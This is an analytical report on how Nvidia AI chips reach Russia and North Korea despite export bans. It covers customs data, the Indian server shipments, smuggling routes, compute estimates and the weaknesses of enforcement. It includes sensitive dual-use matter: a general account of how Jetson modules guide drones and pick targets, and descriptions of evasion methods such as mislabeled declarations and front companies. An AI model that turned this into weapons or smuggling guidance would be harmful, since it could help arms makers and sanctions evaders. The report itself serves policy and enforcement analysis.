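Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so journalists often rely on shipment records that commercial data companies obtain and sell. In June 2025, Yle used Russian customs data from one such company to show that Russia had imported at least €1 billion of aircraft parts despite sanctions, according to European Pravda's *Finnish media outlet discovers how Russia continues to obtain spare parts* (2025). The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Yle combined customs data with police files and court documents for an earlier report on Finnish exporters.

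Such records are more useful for linking a named seller to a named buyer than for calculating totals, because a search for Nvidia products finds only the shipments labeled as such.

Imports of Intel processors show how large the error can be. Russian customs figures showed them falling by 95% in 2024, but the Russian computer maker Rikor told journalists that it bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before. A likely explanation, from an industry executive cited by TechSpot, is that importers often left the word "processor" out of the paperwork.

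Another gap comes from Russia's customs union with Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. Goods that clear customs in Kazakhstan can continue to Russia by truck without an ordinary import declaration at the Russian border. Russian import records may therefore miss an H200 that a trader brings in through Almaty.

Declared values are also unreliable, because importers may understate prices to pay less duty or inflate them to move money out of Russia. Yle's figure is best read as a minimum for the trade recorded as Nvidia's, and it excludes an uncertain amount of other trade.

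### Servers, gaming cards and modules

Nvidia's products differ so much in price and speed that a dollar total is a poor measure of computing power. The H100 in the table is the H200's predecessor, with the same computing speed but less memory. Its price includes a share of the cost of the server that houses it.

| Product | Example | Total processing performance | Approximate price | Main uses |
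|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center chip | H100 | 15,832 | $34,000 (2024) | Training and running large AI models |
| Gaming card | GeForce RTX 4090 | 5,300 | $1,600 (2022 launch) | Games, graphics, small AI projects |
| Small module | Jetson Orin Nano developer kit | 268 | $249 (December 2024) | Robots, cameras, drones |

For $108 million, a buyer could get about 3,200 H100s, 67,000 gaming cards or 430,000 Jetson kits. The H100s would fill a substantial computing center. The Jetson kits could equip a very large number of drones but would be almost useless for training a large model, because their modules are slow and have no fast links to one another.

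The legal categories do not match the commercial ones exactly. The RTX 4090 is a consumer product, but it counts as an advanced AI chip because its score is above 4,800. Even the fastest Jetson Orin module scores about 1,100, which is below every threshold.

### What Ukraine has found in Russian weapons

Ukraine's military intelligence agency takes apart the Russian missiles and drones it recovers and publishes a database of their foreign parts. The database lists 6,284 components from 213 weapons, by Faisal's count. Nine of the components are Nvidia products, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Yle probe finds 300+ firms shipped $108 million of Nvidia chips* (2026).

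TechSpot describes three of the weapons that contained Nvidia hardware:

- The S-71M "Monochrome", a cruise missile, carried a Jetson Orin module that investigators dated to March 2025.
- The V2U, a drone that uses AI, carried a Jetson Orin developer kit, which is a module already mounted on a board with ports for cameras and other equipment.
- The MS001, a Russian variant of the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone, carried a Jetson Orin too. Ukrainian investigators found it in the remains of one shot down in June 2025.

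The missile's module dates from March 2025, so somebody got it into Russia after three years of sanctions. A Russian factory could have bought an older chip legally before the invasion and stored it.

When Ukrainian jamming blocks satellite navigation, a module like the Orin can compare the ground below with stored satellite pictures to work out where the weapon is. Near the target, it can run a detection model that marks the vehicles or buildings in each image, and the flight computer steers toward the one it has selected.

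This takes little computing power. A compact detection model needs roughly 30 billion operations to search one image. At 30 images per second, that is 0.9 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of the Orin Nano's theoretical dense speed. Real software never reaches that speed, but the chip still has plenty of capacity left for navigation or a larger model. Engineers can also train a detection model of this size on a single gaming card, so neither training nor running it requires a data center.

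The database proves that Russian weapons contain these parts, but not how common they are. An entry may record a single find or a component that the factory puts in every missile of that type. Most Russian drones do not need a Jetson. A basic Shahed flies to fixed coordinates, and pilots steer the small attack drones near the front by watching video.

Nvidia is also a minor supplier by value. Yle's total for Nvidia chips works out at perhaps $25 million a year, while Russia imported more than $1.7 billion of American and European chips in 2023, from companies such as Intel, AMD and Analog Devices. Many of the other chips handle power, radio signals or simple control, and a missile cannot fly without them.

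### The servers from India

The strongest public evidence of advanced AI chips reaching Russia is that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, India, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers there between April and August 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Bloomberg* (2024) summarizes the Bloomberg News investigation that uncovered the trade.

Shreya was an unusual seller of AI servers because it had mainly distributed medicines for decades, but it already had ties to Russia. Its founders started it in Moscow in 1995, and it began shipping technology to Russia in September 2022, at first to companies that the United States later sanctioned.

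Bloomberg used data from two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD. All 998 servers with available specifications had H100s. The other 113 may have had H100s or a comparable AMD chip, since Dell offers the model with either. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported the servers, worth $300 million in total. Shreya did not respond to an invitation to comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions*.

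TechSpot reported that the exports were legal under India's trade rules, but they violated American rules unless BIS had licensed them, which is very unlikely. The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya on October 30, 2024, within days of Bloomberg's report.

Each XE9680 holds eight chips, so the 998 servers contained 7,984 H100s. Dividing $300 million by 1,111 servers gives about $270,000 each, or roughly $34,000 per chip including its share of the server.

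The 998 servers alone were worth about $270 million, two and a half times the $108 million that Yle counted for all Nvidia products over more than four years, so Yle's total cannot include most of them. The most likely reason is that customs paperwork for a Dell server may name only Dell. If so, Yle's total could leave out much of the data-center hardware, which usually travels inside another company's server, and better reflect the cards and modules that importers declare under Nvidia's name.

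The trade records end with the two importers. They do not show who runs the servers today or whether all of them stayed in Russia. A trading company could have sold them to a bank, a cloud provider, a weapons institute or a buyer in another country.

### H100s and H200s through China

The evidence for a more recent route is weaker. Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel and website, reported in 2026 that a network of shell companies had sent H100s and H200s to Russia through China. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026) summarizes the findings.

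According to RBC-Ukraine, the supply faltered around the time Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company (he has since returned). Chinese intermediaries who were running out of stock urgently tried to order from an independent American IT company, which refused because it feared prosecution. The summary doesn't include the number of chips or the name of any Russian buyer, so it is evidence that the route exists but not of how large it is.

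The route is plausible because China has a large stock of chips to draw on. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a very wide range of uncertainty. A few percent of that would equal the whole Indian shipment. Licensed H200 sales to China could add to the stock and make it easier for a Russian buyer to find a seller, even though the licenses forbid passing the chips on.

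However, Chinese customers compete for the same chips. A smuggler in Shenzhen who can sell an H200 locally at a good price has little reason to take the extra risk of selling to a Russian buyer unless that buyer pays more.

### How many data-center chips could $108 million buy?

The Indian shipments provide a price for a rough estimate:

number of chips = total spending × share spent on data-center chips ÷ price per chip

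If Russian buyers had spent the entire $108 million on H100 servers at $34,000 per chip, they would have received about 3,200 chips. The share they spent on H100 servers is unknown, but it is certainly below 100% because some of the money went on Jetson modules and other small products.

The price is uncertain too. The Indian servers were declared at about $270,000 each, roughly what such a machine sold for elsewhere in 2024, so the declared price included no obvious smuggling premium. The Russian importers may have added one when they resold the servers. In China's grey market, sellers in July 2025 wanted $420,000 to $490,000 for a rack with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, about 50% above the standard price, according to DIGITIMES. The same markup would bring the price of an H100 to $51,000.

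| Share of the $108 million spent on data-center chips | Chips at $34,000 each | Chips at $51,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 320 | 210 |

The same money would buy more chips if they were older. A used A100, from the generation before the H100, costs much less but has less computing power.

These estimates cover only the trade that Yle could identify. If the Indian records are accurate, Russia received almost 8,000 H100s in five months of 2024, more than the highest number in the table. Adding the two figures could count some chips twice. A reasonable guess is that Russia has imported between 8,000 and 15,000 advanced AI chips since the invasion, but the upper end is mostly an allowance for shipments nobody has found.

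### What Russia had before, and what it has now

Russia had modern equipment before the ban, though it was not a leading AI power. In November 2021, the TOP500 list of the world's fastest publicly known supercomputers included seven Russian machines. Three belonged to the internet company Yandex and together contained about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips. The largest, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th. Sberbank had two smaller AI machines.

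An A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992, so Yandex's three supercomputers had a combined total of about 19 million. The H100s in the Indian servers, shipped over five months, total about 126 million, which on paper is more than six times as much computing power.

It is harder to say how much of this capacity Russian developers can use for large projects. Companies submit their systems to the TOP500 voluntarily, and a Russian company with smuggled chips has good reasons not to. Training a large model requires very fast connections between the chips, so they normally have to be in one place. If the importers sold the servers in batches of ten or twenty to dozens of customers, no customer could train a model on all of them.

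As an upper limit, if one Russian organization installed all 7,984 H100s together, it could train the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the best open models of mid-2024, in a little over five months. Meta used about 31 million hours of H100 time to train that model, and the estimate assumes that the Russian cluster would run as efficiently as Meta's and do nothing else. That would be a real capability, roughly two years behind the best American companies. With 1,600 chips, the middle estimate at the lower price, the training would take more than two years.

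Chinese chips could fill part of the gap. Huawei's Ascend processors are the main alternative to Nvidia's, and China has no law against selling them to Russia. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American rules because they were probably made with American technology. But a sanctioned Russian bank has little to lose by ignoring the warning.

There is little public evidence that Russian companies have bought large numbers of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has had trouble making enough for Chinese customers, and developers used to Nvidia's software have to adapt their programs. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, acknowledged in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. At the end of 2024, President Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI, but joint research does not necessarily give Russia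 any chips.

Russian developers have also reduced their need for chips by building on existing models. In 2025 Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, one of its main language models, on top of Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for free. Starting from a trained model avoids most of the computation needed to train one from scratch. A single server with eight H100s can run many open models for a whole department, including a military one that wants to translate intercepted calls.

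### Has the ban held back large-scale training?

The argument that the ban has held Russia back rests mainly on scale. In early 2022, Meta's new AI cluster had about 6,000 A100s, roughly four times as many as the Russian supercomputer Chervonenkis. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100s in one data center. Even if a single Russian customer got the entire Indian shipment, xAI would have more than twelve times as many chips at that site. American companies have since built much larger sites.

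Money alone does not explain the gap. At $34,000 per chip, 100,000 H100s would cost $3.4 billion, and Sberbank made more than $15 billion in profit in 2024. Without the ban, the bank could have ordered a large cluster directly from Nvidia, with a warranty, technical support and a delivery date. A network of one-time sellers would struggle to supply 100,000 identical chips, along with the switches and cables to connect them, without attracting attention.

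But most countries that face no ban have also fallen far behind the American companies, which have spent more on data centers than almost anyone expected. Russia also lost many of its programmers after the invasion, borrowing became very expensive, and the war takes a large part of the state budget. With free access to Nvidia's chips, Russia would probably have more of them, but not necessarily enough to compete.

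The ban has not prevented all serious training either. In November 2025 Sberbank released GigaChat Ultra, a model with about 700 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), and said it had trained it from scratch. Only a small part of the model works on any one word, so training it takes much less computing power than training a model of the same size that uses every parameter for each word. Sberbank still needed a substantial cluster to build it.

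The ban has therefore very likely kept Russia from building clusters of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, and it has made smaller clusters more expensive and less reliable. But Russia can still get enough chips for AI that is useful to an army or an intelligence service. Under BIS's 2025 standard for D:5 countries, 8,000 H100s count as a serious failure of the ban.

### Has it kept small chips out of weapons?

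Export controls have a worse record with Nvidia's Jetson modules. Russian engineers put them in at least three types of weapon, and at least one module was too new to have come from old stock. The modules are cheap, fit in a coat pocket and have thousands of legitimate buyers. A trader can carry enough for a hundred drones in one suitcase, while a hundred H100s fill a dozen heavy servers.

Even a ban that fails to stop a product can make it scarcer. If smuggling doubles the price of a $249 kit, the increase adds little to the cost of a cruise missile but matters more for a cheap drone meant to be made by the thousand. Irregular deliveries can also force engineers to redesign a weapon around whatever parts arrive. The V2U's use of a developer kit may be a sign of this, since a manufacturer with a normal supplier would usually buy the bare module and design its own board. It may equally show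 that the drone was still close to a prototype.

Without figures for Russian drone production, nobody outside Russia can tell whether the shortage is real. Prices on the Russian market would be better evidence than wreckage. If an Nvidia Jetson costs about the same in Moscow as in Berlin, the ban is barely affecting supply. A price several times higher would suggest that the ban limits how many weapons can carry one.

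Even a complete cutoff would leave Russia with substitutes. The Chinese company Rockchip sells a popular processor, the RK3588, rated at 6 trillion operations per second on AI tasks. That is much slower than the Orin Nano but more than six times what the detection model in the earlier example needs. Russian engineers would have to rewrite some software and accept a less capable weapon, but they could still build one that recognizes a tank.

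## What AI hardware does North Korea have?

Yle could trace Nvidia's products into Russia because importers there file customs declarations and data companies sell copies of them. North Korea publishes no trade statistics. China reports its trade with North Korea every month, but its figures don't include graphics cards that smugglers carry across the border.

Analysts rely on North Korean research papers, state media, wreckage found in Ukraine, and information shared by intelligence services and informants. North Korean scientists probably keep their most sensitive work out of journals, while state media have strong reasons to exaggerate, so the public record could understate or overstate the country's AI hardware.

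The most specific public list of North Korean AI hardware consists of an Nvidia data-center card from 2016, an Nvidia gaming card from 2018 and a Qualcomm smartphone processor, none of which is an advanced AI chip.

### Two South Korean studies

The list comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a state-run South Korean think tank, which published reports on North Korean AI in November 2025 and June 2026.

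The first report was mainly about software. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), INSS found that North Korea had worked since the late 1990s on facial recognition, tracking several moving objects at once, speech synthesis and accent analysis. Its researchers favored "lightweight" algorithms, which need little electricity and little training data. Scientists short of both would probably favor such algorithms, but engineers everywhere also want them for cameras and drones.

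INSS inferred from this work that object tracking could support real-time state surveillance and that synthetic voices could help a hacker pose as someone else. It also warned that AI could speed up cryptocurrency theft.

INSS's June 2026 report named Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 as hardware North Korea uses for AI, according to *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. INSS also reported that North Korea gets export-controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in China and elsewhere. NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* took the report to suggest that the country can make some progress without advanced AI infrastructure.

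Many press accounts of the first report name a different card. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* calls it the "GeForce RTX 2700", a model that Nvidia does not appear to have sold. The second report names the RTX 2070, so somebody probably swapped two digits.

The table compares the three parts with the H200. The scores are estimates from published specifications.

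| Part | Released | Made for | Total processing performance | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 820 | 2016 | Smartphones | Under 50 | Shared with the phone |
| Tesla P100 | 2016 | Data centers | About 340 | 16 GB |
| GeForce RTX 2070 | 2018 | Gaming PCs | About 960 | 8 GB |
| H200 | 2024 | Data centers | 15,832 | 141 GB |

The gaming card scores higher than the older data-center card because Nvidia had added special circuits for AI calculations by the time it made the gaming card. Both cards score well below 1,600, the lowest figure in the AI chip thresholds.

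The RTX 2070 went on sale in October 2018, ten months after UN resolution 2397 banned all electronics exports to North Korea. If the card is in the country, someone broke the ban to get it there. The other two parts could have arrived before the ban.

The list does not show how many of each part North Korea has. AI researchers often name their hardware in papers so that others can compare results. If INSS found the parts in such papers, each entry could refer to a single computer, possibly one in China, where some North Korean scientists have studied.

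### What North Korean scientists publish

38 North, a project of the Stimson Center in Washington, examined the scientific literature in two 2024 studies. Both give an idea of what the scientists needed computers for, but neither was a survey of hardware.

According to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, the government set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and Kim Il Sung University opened a center for advanced technology the next year, whose subjects included speech and text recognition. In 2020 a Pyongyang company launched two phones that it said could recognize faces, voices and fingerprints. Another company advertised security cameras that use neural networks.

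The study's main military example is a battle simulation from 2022. Two North Korean authors used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They rewarded their simulated fighter for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for how much of the battle it survived. 38 North infers that the simulation was meant to represent small artillery engagements. A simulation that simple would probably run on a desktop computer.

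One of the study's researchers may also have written a 2023 paper on transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to a new task. A laboratory could take a free model that recognizes aircraft and retrain it on pictures of South Korean jets, and most of the computation would already have been done on someone else's chips. The study also warned that North Koreans could rent powerful chips through cloud services.

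38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* identified 161 publications with North Korean authors by searching an international database of papers from 2017 to 2023 for about 800 technical keywords. That put the country 145th out of 160, while China had about 860,000 publications. Roughly 70 of the North Korean papers had Chinese co-authors, many of them at universities near the border, even though the UN had restricted scientific cooperation with North Korea since 2016.

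The count is rough because the database leaves out North Korea's own journals, where the battle simulation appeared, and some keywords also pick up work in ordinary statistics. But these errors cannot explain why China's count is several thousand times larger. The co-authorships may matter more for hardware than the total, because a North Korean who works with a Chinese laboratory may be able to use its computers.

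### How quickly foreign parts arrive

A North Korean ballistic missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv on January 2, 2024 is evidence that smuggling does not have to take years, even though the cards are old. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons, examined the wreckage and documented more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them from companies based in the United States.

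Manufacturers often print a date code on a chip, usually the year and week of production. More than three-quarters of the dates the investigators could read fell between 2021 and 2023, and the newest showed that North Korea finished the missile in March 2023 or later. North Korea therefore received the last parts, built the missile and delivered it to Russia, and Russia fired it, all within ten months.

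These were ordinary components that distributors sell by the thousand for jobs such as navigation. An AI server is more expensive and much harder to hide. Still, if a new chip can get into a missile this quickly, slow delivery does not explain why the known AI hardware dates from 2016 to 2018. Price or a shortage of willing sellers might explain it. North Korea may also own better cards that its scientists do not mention in papers.

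Some informants describe newer purchases. Daily NK, a Seoul news site with sources inside North Korea, quoted one in China who said that state agencies were ordering top-end graphics cards, some costing tens of thousands of dollars each, and smuggling them across the land border. Cards at that price would be data-center chips. But this is one anonymous source, who gave no model or quantity, and the story does not establish that any of the expensive cards arrived.

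Daily NK's *North Korean teams hunt advanced military parts abroad* similarly describes teams of about ten people from a weapons research academy who went to the Chinese border city of Dandong and to Russian cities to buy miniature semiconductors. ISW also cites a December 2025 NK News story about a Chinese trader who said he had sold more than 2,000 computers and graphics cards to North Korea, so ordinary cards seem to be available in some quantity.

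The cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2024) found that about 43% of the operating systems it observed on North Korean internet connections were Windows 8 or older. But only a small elite can use the global internet, and a military computing center would be very unlikely to connect to it.

### Weapons with AI, according to Pyongyang

North Korean state media increasingly advertise AI weapons. In March 2025 they showed leader Kim Jong Un inspecting tests of what they called AI suicide drones. A later test revealed a separate series of tactical drones, the Kumsong. South Korean lawmaker Yu Yong-weon said the Kumsong drones "likely have rudimentary AI" for recognizing the shapes of targets, according to Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*.

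In September 2026, Kim Jong Un toured munitions factories and called for AI and automation in weapons (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). A month later, state media announced the test of a torpedo with AI guidance but released no images of it (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*).

None of this identifies a chip. The drone claim is plausible because a phone processor comparable to the Snapdragon 820 can run a small recognition model, and North Korea can get such processors by taking phones apart. The torpedo claim is harder to assess because "AI" could refer to almost any guidance software. Ukraine identified the chips in Russian weapons by taking the weapons apart, but outsiders have had no comparable chance to open a North Korean AI drone.

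### Cryptocurrency theft and chatbots

North Korean hackers steal large amounts of cryptocurrency, about $2 billion in 2025 by an estimate that ISW cites, but nobody has publicly linked a theft to the Nvidia cards on the list. INSS had warned that North Korea could use its cards for such thefts, and headlines about the institute's first report gave the impression that this was already happening.

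Evidence that the hackers use AI has become much stronger since then. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which run AI models on a user's own computer (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says*, 2026). The group had also set up software that finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and passes them to the model, which would be useful for searching stolen files. Genians found these tools, but its list of what they could do in an attack is partly a forecast.

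In November, Google described intrusions in which suspected North Korean hackers exploited AI coding assistants to spread malware at cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe, according to Reddy (2026), *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*. Commercial coding assistants normally run in data centers abroad, so such an attack requires no AI chip in North Korea.

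The same month, 38 North reported that exhibitors at a North Korean technology fair had shown what appears to be the country's first AI chatbot. It answers science and technology questions in Korean and English, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). Morales (2026) adds in *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* that the chatbot bars social and political questions and that users are "fully responsible" for the consequences of using it.

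North Korea presents the model behind its chatbot as its own. Its developers could have trained it from scratch, but adapting a free Chinese model would have been far easier and would have required only a few gaming graphics cards. The chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the country has a large computing center.

### Monitoring since the UN panel ended

Until 2024, a UN panel of eight experts investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea. It could question any government and published its findings regularly. On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while thirteen members of the Security Council voted in favor and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April. One of its last tasks was to send monitors to Ukraine, where they concluded that the wreckage in Kharkiv came from a North Korean missile.

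That October, eleven countries announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Russia cannot veto its work, and members can pool their intelligence. But the team has no UN mandate, so China can ignore its questions more easily than the panel's, and Russia can dismiss its findings as Western accusations.

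A South Korean human rights group counted North Korean vessels at the country's ports to look for the effect on smuggling. It identified 1,929 in 2023 and 3,756 in 2025, according to ISW, with a growing number carrying coal and other minerals to China and Russia. Part of the rise is probably due to North Korea reopening its borders in 2023 after the pandemic. The counts are also little help in estimating graphics card smuggling, because cards, unlike coal, can be moved without a ship large enough for satellites to see.

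The MSMT's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation with Russia. The team wrote that Russia had supplied air-defense systems, jamming equipment and more than a million barrels of oil, and had shared data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine. Its second report, that October, covered hacking and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false names. Neither report includes a transfer of AI chips among its main findings.

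### What Russia provides

Russia's best-documented help for North Korea has been in weapons and expertise. North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian engineers made them more accurate, according to ISW. In Fidelity's *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*, a South Korean military spokesman suggests Russia may have helped with the internal systems of a new radar plane.

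Russia and North Korea also committed to cooperate on AI in their treaty of June 2024, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. In October 2026 their education chiefs agreed to more AI exchanges, as Sokolin (2026) reported in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*. Students can bring home methods and software, and they may get to use better computers while in Russia.

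Drones are the most likely way for Russian AI hardware to reach North Korea. Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, said in June 2025 that Russia was helping North Korea produce Shahed-type long-range attack drones. The Russian MS001 variant carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, so if Russia shares that design, it might send the modules too. A year later, ISW wrote that North Korea had not yet demonstrated such a drone.

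Russia has less reason to part with H100s, because its own companies struggle to buy them. But a few servers would be little to give in return for artillery shells and soldiers, and Russia could give North Korea much of the same benefit by letting North Koreans use servers in Moscow.

### What a few old cards can do

A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so it fits easily on an RTX 2070. Such a model can draft phishing emails in fluent English, summarize stolen documents and write simple code. The card can also train a small target-recognition model.

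Training a large language model from scratch is another matter. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Suppose a North Korean institute has ten P100s, each running at 40% of its theoretical speed of about 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Model | Training text | Operations | Time on ten P100s |
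|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 16 days |
| 8 billion parameters | 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ | About 3 years |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (405 billion) | 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 14,000 years |

The estimate in the last row is optimistic, since the model would not fit in the cards' memory. With a hundred cards, the institute could train the middle model in about three and a half months, although a free Chinese model of that size would almost certainly be better. A thousand P100s would still need 140 years to train the largest model.

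The known hardware is therefore enough for most of the uses INSS described, including face recognition and phishing. It would not let North Korea build a leading model or process a whole country's intercepted calls.

### Is the ban the tightest limit?

*김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* ("North Korea's cyber-AI national strategy in the Kim Jong Un era"), by a South Korean researcher (윤, 2025), lists three structural constraints on North Korea: limited hardware, energy problems, and too little data because the country's network is closed. Poverty is probably another.

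North Korea is very poor, but its government can find money for its priorities. One percent of the $2 billion that its hackers reportedly stole in 2025, or $20 million, would buy about 590 H100s at $34,000 each, the price in the Indian shipments to Russia. The money has other uses, including missiles and fuel, but a computing center of that size would cost little compared with the destroyers that Kim is building.

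North Korea could also power such a center. The 74 servers needed for 590 chips would draw about one megawatt with cooling. South Korea's statistics office estimates that North Korea generates around 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 3,000 megawatts. Blackouts are common, but the state could give an important site its own generators. Engineers can also save a training run at intervals and resume it when the power returns. Electricity would become a serious obstacle for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size of xAI's first, which would need roughly 5% of the country's output.

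North Korea's main obstacle to getting data-center chips is probably finding someone who will sell them in quantity. The bans are a large part of that difficulty, because sellers risk prosecution or losing access to American goods. Competition from Chinese buyers adds to it. The ban does little more than raise the price of old gaming cards.

This conclusion depends partly on an absence of evidence, and North Korea may not have tried very hard. Its hackers can use foreign AI services, and its universities use ChatGPT, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*. A government that can adapt free models may see little point in training its own. More chips would also not solve the shortage of data, though foreign models reduce that problem because they are already trained on text from the open internet.

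One server with eight H100s has about as much total processing performance as 370 P100s. If Daily NK's source is right about the expensive orders, a single delivery that got past the ban could provide more processing performance than all the AI hardware that INSS identified.

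## Why is diversion hard to detect and stop?

An AI server usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells chips to a company such as Dell or Super Micro, which builds them into a server and sells it to a distributor. The distributor may sell it to a reseller or a data center. Each seller has to check its customer, and officials can inspect the paperwork, the shipment or the data center. But most of these checks rely on what someone earlier in the chain declared, so one convincing lie about the final buyer can get a server past several of them.

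### The seller's checks

On May 13, 2025, BIS published guidance for companies that sell advanced AI chips. It lists eleven "red flags", signs that a customer may be planning to divert them. The guidance creates no new license requirement, but a seller that ships despite a red flag will find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to know what would happen. The main warning signs are:

- The customer bought no such chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or its orders rose sharply afterward.
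- The customer has almost no presence online, or gives a home address for an order too large for personal use.
- The seller cannot find out where the chips will go or where the customer's parent company is based.
- The named recipient is a bank, freight forwarder or other business with no obvious need for large numbers of AI chips.
- The customer shares an address with a company on a US restricted list, or has a very similar one.
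- The data center cannot show that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
- A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS also wants sellers to check every new customer, even without a red flag. It asks them to get a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what, and a letter from the data center confirming that it can run them.

Checking a buyer's electricity supply is among the most useful checks because a front company can invent a customer more easily than a power supply. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers together have a few hundred. A seller that asked where the company would get that much power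 would have had good reason to stop the sale.

BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 5,900 H100s. That threshold makes sense if the concern is a Chinese company training a leading model, but it does less to catch an order of fifty chips, which would matter a great deal to North Korea.

Some of the red flags also fit honest customers. One is having bought no chips before October 2022, but many AI companies did not exist then. The list of red flags is public, so a dishonest buyer knows which questions to expect.

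Sales sometimes go ahead despite obvious warning signs. BIS has long told exporters to be suspicious of orders that do not fit the buyer's line of business. Yet Shreya, an Indian company that mainly distributed medicines, shipped 1,111 AI servers to Russia in 2024.

### The goods Russia wants most

The Jetson modules in Russian drones are too slow to count as advanced AI chips, so the AI red flags do not cover them. For simpler goods, exporters use the Common High Priority List, which the United States drew up with the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan. The February 2024 version contains fifty customs codes for goods that Russian arms makers need. Investigators have found many of these goods in weapons in Ukraine.

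The list has four tiers. The first includes integrated circuits, because Russia makes few advanced ones and depends on a small number of foreign manufacturers. The second covers parts such as radio navigation equipment and certain capacitors. The third includes the code for computer processing units, which fits many servers. The fourth includes machines for making and testing electronics.

The list uses customs codes, so people who have never read the EAR can apply it. A bank clerk in Istanbul can compare the code on an invoice with the list and ask why a new company is sending integrated circuits to Russia. But the codes are so broad that the same one can cover a data-center processor and the chip in a washing machine. The world's factories also ship around a trillion semiconductors a year.

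When EU exporters sell these goods abroad, the contract term forbidding reexport to Russia must include adequate remedies for a breach, such as a financial penalty. A seller that learns of a breach must report it to its government. Since December 2024, EU companies that sell high-priority goods have also had to assess the risk of diversion and make the foreign companies they control do the same.

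The contract binds only the company that signs it. A Kazakh distributor can keep its promise and still sell to a local shop that may have promised nothing. If the distributor breaks its promise, the European seller can claim a penalty, but a company set up for a single deal may have no money left by then.

### Export declarations and customs

A company that ships advanced AI chips from the United States has to file an electronic declaration that describes the goods, states their value and classification, and names the recipient. Officials can screen these declarations by computer, but the screening relies on information the exporter provides.

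*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Alan Hao Hsu's company in Texas exported H100s and H200s labeled as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". The scheme involved $160 million worth of chips. An automated search of declarations for advanced AI chips would have no basis for flagging a shipment labeled as adapters.

Many shipments never appear in US export filings. If a factory in Taiwan sends a server directly to Dubai, the EAR apply to the server, but nobody files a US export declaration because it wasn't shipped from the United States.

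Customs officers in transit countries then have to find the goods. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Port Klang, Malaysia's main port, handles the equivalent of more than ten million standard containers a year, so an officer there has little chance of finding one crate without a tip.

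Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips since July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes investigations in both countries and charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Both governments have laws to enforce and at least some reason to cooperate with Washington.

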